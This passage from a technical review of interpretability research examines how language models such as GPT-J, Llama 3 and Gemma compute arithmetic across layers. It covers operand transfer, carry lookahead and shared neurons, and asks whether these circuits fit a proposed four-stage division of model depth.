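Two ablation tests compared these shared neurons with random sets of the same size. The first test mean-ablated all other neurons in the late layers. Faithfulness for addition and subtraction came close to the full model's once the shared set was drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, but it rose more gradually for multiplication and division. The second test ablated only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Ablating random neurons instead had little effect.

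Both tests left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so they support a shared result computation but cannot show that the numbers reach it by the same route in every format. The late neurons can therefore be shared even though the All-for-One subgraph fails on word problems and code. In a short program, the model has to connect each variable name with its value, and in a story it has to infer the operation from words such as "together". The subgraph blocks much of the communication between tokens that these steps seem to require. If the early layers handle these steps differently for each format but then pass on the operands in a common form, the same late neurons can finish the calculation. Restoring the subgraph's attention one layer at a time on word problems would show which communication it lacks.

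Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that Llama 3 8B solved as code or a word problem but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. However, the shared neurons help write the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run could fix the output even if the original mistake occurred earlier, for instance in the operand transfer.

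The shared neurons also tend to follow similar rules in each format. Among addition neurons that matched a rule, 54% had the same classification in all three formats, compared with about 5% by chance. For the other operations, the share was 20% to 25%.

### Number words and ordinary language

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) report in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also use similar connections for arithmetic written in digits and in words. They tested five models on ten tasks, including "2 * 12 + 3", the same problem in words, and grammatical agreement. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the answer and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit.

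They then ran the model on one task using the circuit from another, setting every connection outside that circuit to its value on a comparison prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit fully restores the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it restores none of it. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness on sums written in digits.

| Task on which the circuit was found | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
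|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Math word problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Turning a formula into words | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Turning words into a formula | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Naming a category, such as "flower" for roses | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

In Qwen3-8B, the circuit found on sums in words is as faithful on digit sums as the circuit found on digits. But the circuit for turning words into a formula, which requires no calculation, is 90% as faithful. Circuits of this size therefore seem to include many connections for reading numbers and operators. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on that task, the conversion circuits did worse on sums.

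The separation from language is also uneven. Qwen3-8B's circuit for sums has a faithfulness between −0.01 and 0.07 on subject–verb agreement, pronoun agreement and category naming, but the circuits for those three language tasks achieve roughly 40% to 50% of what the arithmetic circuit achieves on sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few influential connections may support several tasks.

These comparisons show which connections the tasks share, but not the layers where the result arises. They also score only the first token of the answer. For an answer of 27, the first token is the whole number in Llama but only the digit 2 in Qwen and Gemma.

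### When every digit is a token

Llama 3 reads 147 as one token and can produce 402 in one forward pass. Gemma and Qwen read "1", "4" and "7" at three positions and write "4", "0" and "2" in three passes. After writing the 4, the model predicts the 0 from the position of that 4. This position starts with no information about the operands, so attention has to bring information from earlier positions to a new position for each digit.

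The model also computes less in each pass. Baeumel and colleagues searched Gemma 2 9B for neurons sensitive to each column of a three-digit sum as the model predicted the first digit. From layer 28 to the end, 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons were sensitive to the hundreds column. A large group for the tens column appeared in layers 28 to 31 and then mostly disappeared. The researchers found no group for the units column. Llama 3 8B has groups for all three columns.

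None of the sums in that search involved a carry, so Gemma didn't need the tens column to get the first digit right. The researchers suggest that the short-lived tens group checks whether a carry is coming.

### How far ahead a model looks for a carry

In column addition, the carry into the next column is

$$c_{i+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{t_i+c_i}{10}\right\rfloor$$

where $t_i$ is the sum of the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ is the carry into that column. We calculate carries from right to left, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer is 4 only because the units produce a carry.

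*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead. This is enough unless the digits in that column add up to 9, in which case the model has to guess. While Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B were predicting the hundreds digit, linear probes could read that digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit with less than 24% accuracy in every layer. The models made most of their first-digit errors on sums such as 246 + 155 and 256 + 142, where the tens digits add up to 9.

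Gemma's overall error rate fits a one-column lookahead less closely than the paper suggests. The paper predicts that this lookahead gets 97.4% of first digits right, close to Gemma's 97.1% without a solved example and 98.0% with one, but it treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. If the digits are evenly distributed, 10 of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9, and the prediction falls to 95%. Gemma does better than that, so it may use a little information from the units digits.

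Llama 3 8B has a similar limit when a number needs more than one token. It splits each operand of 111,382 + 111,634 into two three-digit tokens and has to write "223" before "016". The last digit of 223 depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply for such sums, but not when the hundreds digits produced the carry on their own. When predicting a carry, the model apparently takes into account only one digit position of the next token, even though that token contains three digits.

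The continuous carry estimate that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B offers another explanation. They define the quantity being estimated as

$$\Phi=\frac{t_{i-1}}{10}+\frac{t_{i-2}}{100}+\cdots$$

The true carry into column $i$ is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so a small error in estimating it can remove the carry. The two explanations differ on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. Under one-column lookahead, 250 + 140 and 256 + 142 are equally difficult. With a noisy estimate of $\Phi$, 256 + 142 should cause more errors, because its $\Phi$ is 0.98, which is closer to 1 than the 0.90 for 250 + 140.

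### Where carries appear inside the model

Wen and colleagues mainly examined the last layer, so their results cannot show where the model first estimates the carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) trained probes on every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct at the final token, using three-digit sums. Probe accuracy for carries began rising at about layer 14 and was almost perfect by layer 19. Accuracy for the sum rose sharply around layer 16 and also levelled off near 100% at layer 19. The probes thus give no sign of a separate carry stage before or after the addition.

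Probes are weak evidence on this point, however, because a linear probe can itself compute a carry from the separate digits, just as it can compute a sum. The test for the sum was also narrow, since each probe distinguished between only ten neighbouring answers, such as 500 to 509. The swaps of digit groups in Llama 3 8B are stronger evidence that the model handles carries separately, because they usually left out the carry.

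The carry step can be easier to see in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), a model for five-digit addition uses some attention heads to add digit pairs and others to apply carries. The researchers chose the number of heads that separated these jobs most clearly, so this is a favourable example.

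*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) examines a six-layer multiplication model that writes a space before every digit and predicts the digit from that space. The researchers replaced the vector at the space with one from another problem whose column was the same except for the carry. In 85% to 95% of cases, the model then wrote the digit that the new carry implied. A swap after the last layer would prove little, since the vector there alone determines the next digit.

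Putting the lowest digit first can also remove the lookahead problem. Maltoni and Ferrara trained small transformers on binary numbers in this order, which made learning much faster. A pre-trained model can achieve something similar by writing out the columns from right to left, so that each carry is in the text and the model can attend to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses four-digit sums of this kind to change the carry entering a column while keeping the other digits fixed.

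### Do longer numbers use different heads?

The heads that matter for addition can change with the length of the operands. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on all 64 combinations of operand lengths from one to eight digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and was usually higher when the longer operand came first. They then patched the output of each attention head and compared the effects across combinations.

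The results roughly formed three groups. When both operands had the same length, most of the influential heads were in layers 14 to 17 of 26, at relative depths of 0.54 to 0.65. When one operand had a single digit, there were two peaks, one in the early layers and one later. For other unequal lengths, the influential heads were spread through the model.

Sun and colleagues interpret these differences as changes of algorithm. But Gemma splits numbers into digits, so changing an operand's length also changes where its hundreds or units are in the prompt. The model may need different heads to find the same digits, even if later MLPs add them in the same way. Sun and colleagues cannot test this because they did not patch the MLPs, which they assumed mainly retrieve facts. The experiments on GPT-J and Llama suggest that omitting the MLPs leaves out most of the result computation.

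### Does grouped-query attention narrow the transfer?

In standard attention, each head has its own query, key and value matrices. Queries and keys determine how much weight a head gives to each position, and values determine what it copies from there. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Llama 3 8B uses it, with four query heads per set, while GPT-J and Pythia use standard attention. This sharing may explain why Llama 3 8B can move the operands in two layers, while GPT-J and Pythia need seven or eight.

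*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found more concentrated circuits in Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, than in Pythia models. The paper tested three tasks, none of them arithmetic. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, one after another, to reduce performance by 80%.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
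| Identifying the recipient in a sentence | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts known across the model family | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

These counts are not directly comparable. Removing one set of values in Qwen2.5 affects every query head that uses it, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the 7B model. For names and facts, the decisive head in both models is in layer 0, so removing it may damage basic processing that many tasks need. Venkatesh also notes that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models.

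The placements of the operand transfer allow a rough test of the idea for arithmetic. The layers below come from patching attention.

| Model | Query heads per set of keys and values | Layers where operands reach the final token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1 | 11–18 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 17–19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 15–16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 39 |

The three models with grouped-query attention have the narrowest windows, as the hypothesis predicts. But OLMo 2 7B, which doesn't share keys and values, needs only three layers, much closer to Llama's window than to GPT-J's. OLMo is much newer and better at arithmetic than GPT-J, and either difference could explain its shorter transfer.

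In Llama 3 8B, query heads 0 to 3 in each layer share one set of keys and values, heads 4 to 7 share the next, and so on. The five heads that Mamidanna and colleagues kept for three-operand sums (15.3, 15.13, 15.31, 16.1 and 16.21, numbered by layer and then head) all use different sets, so sharing does not force the transfer through one part of the layer.

Evidence from older Llama models makes the hypothesis even less likely. The original LLaMA 7B uses standard attention, yet Yu and Ananiadou found only three heads whose removal badly hurt its arithmetic. Grouped-query attention may still help narrow the transfer in Llama 3, but a few middle-layer heads already mattered most before the smaller Llama models used it.

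## What general stages have been proposed for the depth of a language model?

In most of the models studied, the operands reach the final token near the middle of the network, and the result forms after that. This order might be specific to arithmetic, or it might follow from a division of the layers into stages that holds for any text. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed such a division in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, after deleting and reordering whole layers to see which ones a model can do without.

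### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad and colleagues studied 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models have 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general writing.

To delete a layer, the researchers zeroed the outputs of its attention heads and MLP, so the next layer received the residual stream unchanged. To swap two neighbouring layers, they ran the layers in an order such as 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Both changes are possible because every layer reads and writes vectors of the same size.

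Without retraining, the altered models retained 72% to 95% of the original top predictions. Each altered model had only one change, so these figures don't show the effect of removing many layers at once. They also must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that some neighbouring layers can work in either order.

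Without its first layer, a model makes predictions with high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over many tokens rather than concentrated on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding table, which converts each token's vector into the form that later layers expect. Without it, every later layer gets input unlike anything it received in training. They add that the first layer depends only on the current token. That isn't strictly true, since its attention heads can already attend to earlier tokens, but it is true of the first MLP in Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so that MLP's only input is the embedding.

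Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. The final MLPs produce the largest outputs, and few or no layers follow them to correct a mistake.

### The four stages and their markers

The first proposed stage is detokenization, in which the model joins tokens that belong together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons for "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Lad and colleagues identify this stage by the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens, which is high in early layers and falls with depth. They also found heads that join word pieces, such as head 5 of layer 2 in Pythia 2.8B (relative depth 0.06), which moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.

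Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that the falling share could mean either that later heads read from farther away or that they spread their attention over more tokens. Lad and colleagues also do not say at what depth the stage ends. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses activation patching to place detokenization in the first 6% to 30% of layers across twelve models, which would be the first two to ten layers of a 32-layer model. How far it extends depends on how a model encodes token positions, not on its size.

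In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds up information about meaning but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. To look for such information, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Even at its peak, it was only in the low 60s percent, compared with 50% for guessing. Over the same layers, the logit lens showed high entropy, meaning that the predicted probability was still spread over many tokens.

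The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the midpoint, where entropy starts to fall. Many components together turn the features into candidate next tokens. The stage is marked by the appearance of prediction neurons, whose output vectors strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and leave most others unchanged. Suppression neurons instead strongly lower the logits of a few tokens. Lad and colleagues identified both types from the weights alone.

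To test whether such neurons work as a group, they trained probes on 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used several neurons beat every single-neuron probe and sometimes beat the model's own predictions. This shows that the neurons carry different information about the suffix, but it doesn't show that the model combines that information.

In the fourth stage, residual calibration, the model removes obsolete features and adjusts its confidence. This stage covers roughly the last tenth of the network, where prediction neurons become rarer, suppression neurons become more common, and the MLP outputs grow. Running a block of five layers twice lowered the entropy of the final prediction when the block came from the second half of the network. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved scores on standard benchmarks.

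Lad and colleagues report approximate depths for their models as a group. The table converts these depths into layer numbers for three of the models.

| Marker | Relative depth | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy begins to fall and prediction neurons appear (ensembling begins) | about 0.5 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| Prediction neurons are most common | about 0.85 | 10 | 27 | 41 |
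| Prediction neurons become rarer (calibration begins) | about 0.9 | 11 | 29 | 43 |

In GPT-2 small, the calibration stage would be a single layer. The boundaries between stages are not sharp, and the markers overlap. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in some layers are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues became more cautious about the scheme over time. Their June 2025 preprint calls the last stage "residual sharpening" and presents the four stages as a "framework", though it also calls them a hypothesis. It describes the stages as universal, which is a strong claim to base on 16 fairly small models. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renames the last stage "residual calibration" and replaces "framework" with "hypothesis".

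### Why a model can lose a layer that it normally uses

A model can still work after any one of its middle layers is deleted, even if that layer matters in normal use. The output of every earlier layer remains in the residual stream, and later layers can respond to what is missing.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each attention layer, they calculated its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

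For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, because the replacement removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less when the output of the attention layer that promoted this token was replaced.

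In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite for backup heads. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units, so its training had never exposed it to missing parts.

McGrath and colleagues replaced attention outputs on factual questions, so their 70% figure does not directly apply to whole layers and general text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) comes closer to that setting by testing individual attention heads in Pythia 1B on a million tokens of the Pile. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads, including some in the last layer. Since no attention or MLP layer follows those heads, the final normalization step must cause at least part of the compensation.

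The robustness may also have causes other than compensation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the prediction error of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. If 30 layers each add a noisy correction, losing one changes little, and no other layer has to react. Lad and colleagues likewise think that overlapping pathways through the residual stream allow a model to tolerate the loss of one pathway. To find out how much each cause contributes, an experimenter would have to delete whole layers and measure how the outputs of later layers change, as McGrath and colleagues did for attention.

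The deletion results are weak evidence about what the middle layers do. The evidence for the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling comes mainly from the logit lens and the neuron counts.

### Do the later layers compute anything new?

Csordás and colleagues asked whether deep models use their extra layers to build on earlier results or only to make smaller adjustments. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and took most measurements on ten school-level word problems. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers.

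They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the layers after it, yet it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They also tried skipping a layer only at earlier tokens. For layers in the second half, this had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for a few layers at the very top.

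Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the prediction of the current token. Logit lens results support this, because the lens's top five tokens begin to match the final ones at about the same depth. The conclusion fits the boundary that Lad and colleagues place at the midpoint, and the idea of an ensemble whose members contribute independently. Late layers could still do new computation. If a late layer computed a result for the current token alone, and later layers added to it without needing it as an input, it would look like refinement in these tests.

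If a model solved problems step by step through its layers, problems with more steps should use deeper layers. To test this, the researchers calculated a depth score,

$$d=\sum_{l} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

where $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at later tokens. The score is an average layer number that gives more weight to layers with larger effects. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. Each level had 20 examples.

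They also erased individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing a token's vector at one layer with an average vector. In an arithmetic problem with several steps, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had carried out the steps in successive layers, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered into deeper layers. The results were less clear for questions that combine two facts.

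The depth score averages over all layers, including those that every problem needs, so a few extra layers of work on hard problems would hardly change it. But Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion with Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers in effective use stayed about the same as models grew, and it did not increase for harder tasks or in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The last result suggests that these models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more per token.

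Another experiment supports comparing models by relative depth. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. This need not be true of all transformers, though. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on mathematics alone, the models used deeper layers for later steps.

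### Early guesses and late corrections

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, argue that how a model uses its depth depends on what it has to predict. They read the intermediate layers of four models with the tuned lens, a logit lens that first applies a correction trained separately for each layer. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions.

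Gupta and colleagues describe the early choices as statistical guesses. But the lens's corrections are trained to match the model's final output, and when a layer holds little information about the next token, the best match is a list of common words. The team got the same result when common tokens counted for much less in training, so a simple bias towards them is not the cause. Even so, the finding may show only that the early layers lack information, not that the model makes a guess and later revises it.

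The same lens gives the average layer at which a predicted token first emerges. These are approximate figures for Pythia 6.9B:

| Predicted token | Layer, out of 32 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 0.16 |
| Fact that fits in one token | 15 | 0.47 |
| First token of a three-token fact, such as "New York City" | 27 | 0.84 |
| Second token | 20 | 0.63 |
| Third token | 12 | 0.38 |

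On multiple-choice questions, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) became the top-ranked predictions in the first half of the network, and the choice between them came later. Patching supports this without relying on the lens. The researchers took the vector at the answer position from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it into a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one.

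The early determiners seem to conflict with the second stage proposed by Lad and colleagues, in which the model makes little progress towards predicting the next token. Part of the difference comes from the lenses, because the plain logit lens misses information that is not yet in output form. Lad and colleagues also averaged over all tokens, which hides the easy ones.

The disagreement with Csordás and colleagues is partly about what counts as using depth. Gupta and colleagues record when the final answer first becomes visible, whereas Csordás and colleagues record which layers affect later computation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) shows that these two measures can give different results in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. When the fine-tuning preserved general language ability, plausible answers did not appear earlier on easier problems,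 but the models used more of their early layers to gather information on harder ones. With fewer constraints on the fine-tuning, both measures changed with difficulty.

### Different boundaries in different models

Other researchers divide the layers into three stages. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes that early layers encode a question such as "What is the capital of France?", middle layers derive the answer, and final layers put it into words. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes stages that first mix information across tokens, then compress it, and finally refine the prediction. Both schemes, like those of Lad et al. and Csordás et al., end with layers that prepare the output.

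They differ more in where information moves between tokens. This mixing often peaks in the early layers, as the detokenization stage would predict, but Llama models can also mix heavily in the middle layers. The stage boundaries can also shift between model families. For mathematical word problems, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) places two boundaries at relative depths of 0.45 and 0.50 in Llama 3.3 70B, but at about 0.65 and 0.77 in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

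## Do the arithmetic circuits follow those stages?

Lad and colleagues inferred their four stages from averages over many tokens of ordinary text, while the arithmetic experiments trace particular numbers through particular layers. An arithmetic circuit could follow the stages in four senses, and it can do so in one sense but not another. Its steps could come in the same order, happen at the same depths, or do the work the stages describe, or the circuit could tolerate losing the same layers.

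### The placements side by side

In the stage template, prediction ensembling starts at a relative depth of about 0.5 and residual calibration at about 0.9. The table shows the relative depth of each arithmetic step and the method used to locate it.

| Model (layers) | Step at the final token | Method | Source | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12) | Heads bring in the start year | path patching | Hanna and colleagues | 5–9 | 0.42–0.75 |
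| GPT-2 small (12) | MLPs process it and favour later years | path patching | Hanna and colleagues | 8–11 | 0.67–0.92 |
| GPT-J (28) | Attention brings in the operands | activation patching | Stolfo and colleagues | 11–18 | 0.39–0.64 |
| GPT-J (28) | MLP effect on the result peaks | activation patching | Stolfo and colleagues | 19–20 | 0.68–0.71 |
| GPT-J (28) | MLPs build the helix of the sum | helix fits and patching | Kantamneni and Tegmark | 14–18 | 0.50–0.64 |
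| GPT-J (28) | MLPs turn the helix into logits | helix fits and patching | Kantamneni and Tegmark | 19–27 | 0.68–0.96 |
| GPT-2 XL (48), fine-tuned | Numbers close to the answer score highest | logit lens | Zhou and colleagues | 20–30 | 0.42–0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | Attention brings in the operands | restricted attention | Mamidanna and colleagues | 15–16 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | Answer becomes readable | linear probe | *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | from 16 | from 0.50 |
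| Llama 3 8B (32) | Answer enters the top three tokens | logit lens | Mamidanna and colleagues | from about 24 | from about 0.75 |

The comparison is valid only if all the papers number layers the same way. Hanna and colleagues number GPT-2 small's last MLP 11, and Kantamneni and Tegmark number GPT-J's last MLP 27, so both count from zero. Mamidanna and colleagues state that they do too. Stolfo and colleagues count from one in their equations. If they also do so in their plots, GPT-J's attention site moves to 0.36–0.61 and its MLP peak to 0.64–0.68.

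*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* refers to "layers [16,32]", although the model's last layer is 31 when counting from zero. The layer number in its probe result still seems to be counted from zero. If it were counted from one, the probe would read the answer one layer before head 16.21 fetches the first operand. A shift of one layer would not change the conclusions below.

### Why a probe finds the answer before the logit lens

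In Llama 3 8B, the probe reads the answer from layer 16, but the logit lens does not show it clearly until about layer 24. Both methods give each candidate answer $k$ a score from the vector $h$ at the final token:

$$\text{probe: } w_k^{(l)}\cdot h \qquad\qquad \text{lens: } u_k\cdot h$$

The researchers train the probe's weights $w_k^{(l)}$ separately for each layer $l$, so the probe can use whatever directions encode the answer. The lens can use only the fixed output vectors $u_k$. If layer 17 stores the sum in directions at right angles to all the $u_k$, the probe can predict the sum perfectly even though the lens shows no sign of it.

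The two tests also differ in difficulty. The probe's output is limited to 1,000 possible answers, whereas Mamidanna and colleagues counted a lens reading as correct only if the answer was among the top three tokens in the whole vocabulary. Their prompts had three operands and the probe's had two. These differences in set-up may explain some of the eight-layer gap.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues could swap the answer by intervening after the MLP in layer 18, at a relative depth of 0.56, which falls between the two readings. The model therefore already holds the sum in a form later layers can use well before the lens shows it, so 0.75 is an upper limit on the relative depth at which the model computes the result.

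Lens results are also hard to compare across models. The GPT-2 XL row records numbers within about 10 of the answer, a much looser standard than an exact match. GPT-2 models also use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which, as Lad and colleagues note, forces the input and output spaces to look alike. A number that a head copies from its own position may therefore already be close to output form, which could be one reason the copied start year stands out so clearly in GPT-2 small. In a model with separate matrices, a copied operand can be present but barely show up in the lens.

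### How much of the order does the architecture force?

In each model where researchers have located both steps, the operands start to reach the final token before the result forms there. This order resembles the template, in which a model first builds features and then turns them into predictions. However, the architecture would produce most of this order even if the model had no stages.

The MLPs at the final token cannot compute a sum until attention has written information about the operands there. Any model that adds at the final token must therefore move this information first, whether or not its layers form four stages. Observing this order is not evidence for or against the four-stage template.

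One of the two things the architecture leaves open is the token position where the calculation happens. The same-result swaps in GPT-J tested this, but the template doesn't specify it because it describes only depth.

Models differ in how cleanly they separate fetching operands from computing with them. A model could fetch 25, work out its last digit and rough size, fetch 7 a few layers later, and combine the two later still. The architecture does not require a sharp boundary between fetching and computing, so finding one would be some evidence for stages. Llama 3 8B comes close to a sharp boundary, transferring operands in only two layers. The steps overlap in GPT-J, where attention brings in operands in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs 14 to 18 build the sum. They also overlap in GPT-2 small, where head 9.1 still delivers the start year one layer after MLP 8 has begun to process it.

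### Factual recall takes a different route

In factual recall, the step that determines the answer comes before attention moves the information, whereas in arithmetic it comes after. When GPT-J recalls which country Paris is the capital of, the late MLPs at the final token matter far less than in arithmetic. Stolfo and colleagues connect this with 2023 work by Geva and colleagues, in which early MLPs at the subject's position retrieve stored information about the subject, and attention then extracts the requested attribute and moves it.

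In both routes, early MLPs first process the important tokens at their own positions. The routes differ in whether attention then moves an input to the calculation or something close to the answer to the final token.

Questions that combine two facts complicate this account. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", Biran and colleagues found that models identify John Lennon early, at the song title, and move that information to the final token. Models then recall his spouse in later layers, according to Mamidanna and colleagues' summary of this line of research. Because this second recall comes after the move, it resembles arithmetic more than simple recall does.

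The route depends on the task, and neither the architecture nor the four stages fully determine it. Nor can all these cases be explained by a rule that the model computes a result at the first position where all the inputs are available. In "25 + 7 + 13 =", the 25 is available at the "7" position, but the model does not seem to add the two numbers there.

GPT-J does both tasks with the same layers. This matters for the template because we can't tell from a relative depth of 0.5 whether a layer's attention is moving unprocessed inputs or a nearly finished answer.

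### Do the steps fall at the predicted depths?

The template matches the circuits better on depth, at least in the Llama models. In Llama 3 8B, the transfer ends at a relative depth of 0.50, where the template says ensembling should begin. Llama 3 70B moves its operands at 0.49. Other models fit less well, as the next table shows. The table's placements come from path patching (GPT-2 small), restricted attention (Pythia and Llama 3 8B) and activation patching (the rest).

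| Model | Transfer layers | Share of all layers | Centre of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5–9 of 12 | 42% | 0.58 |
| GPT-J | 11–18 of 28 | 29% | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 9–15 of 32 | 22% | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17–19 of 32 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15–16 of 32 | 6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 of 42 | 2% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 39 of 80 | 1% | 0.49 |

The centres range from 0.38 to 0.67 of the way through the network. The widths vary even more, from two-fifths of the layers to a single layer. Different methods and cutoffs explain some of this variation. For GPT-J, restricting attention gives layers 9 to 16, while patching gives layers 11 to 18. But this two-layer shift cannot explain why GPT-J needs eight layers and Llama 3 70B needs only one.

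The placement of the result computation is weaker evidence for the stages than it seems, because a match is likely once the operands arrive near the middle of the model. Suppose the operands reach the final token by depth 0.5. The model must then finish the sum before the output at 1.0, and the ensembling stage runs from 0.5 to 0.9. A computation placed at random in the remaining layers would fall into that stage four times out of five.

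The template could still hold if its boundaries differ between model families and arithmetic shifts with them. The four-stage analysis of word problems described earlier gives this some support. It put the boundaries later in Gemma 2 9B than in Llama 3.3 70B, close to the depths at which Gemma and Llama 3 70B move their operands. But those boundaries also come from mathematical problems, so the agreement does not connect arithmetic to stages that hold for all text. It may only show that two ways of studying arithmetic give the same answer.

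Relative depth may also be the wrong scale. If addition takes a fixed number of layers, as the late probe readings in the smallest Llama model suggested, a shallow model will finish it at a greater relative depth, whatever its stages are.

### Is adding feature engineering or prediction ensembling?

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, building the helix of the sum sounds like the feature engineering stage, and turning that helix into logits sounds like the prediction ensembling stage.

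GPT-J builds the sum later than the template predicts, at 0.50 to 0.64 of its depth. Feature engineering should give way to ensembling at the midpoint, and the switch to writing logits comes at 0.68. We could call building the sum feature engineering wherever it occurs, but then the label no longer predicts a depth. If we assign stages by depth instead, ensembling has to include constructing a new feature on which the prediction depends. Either choice makes the template less informative.

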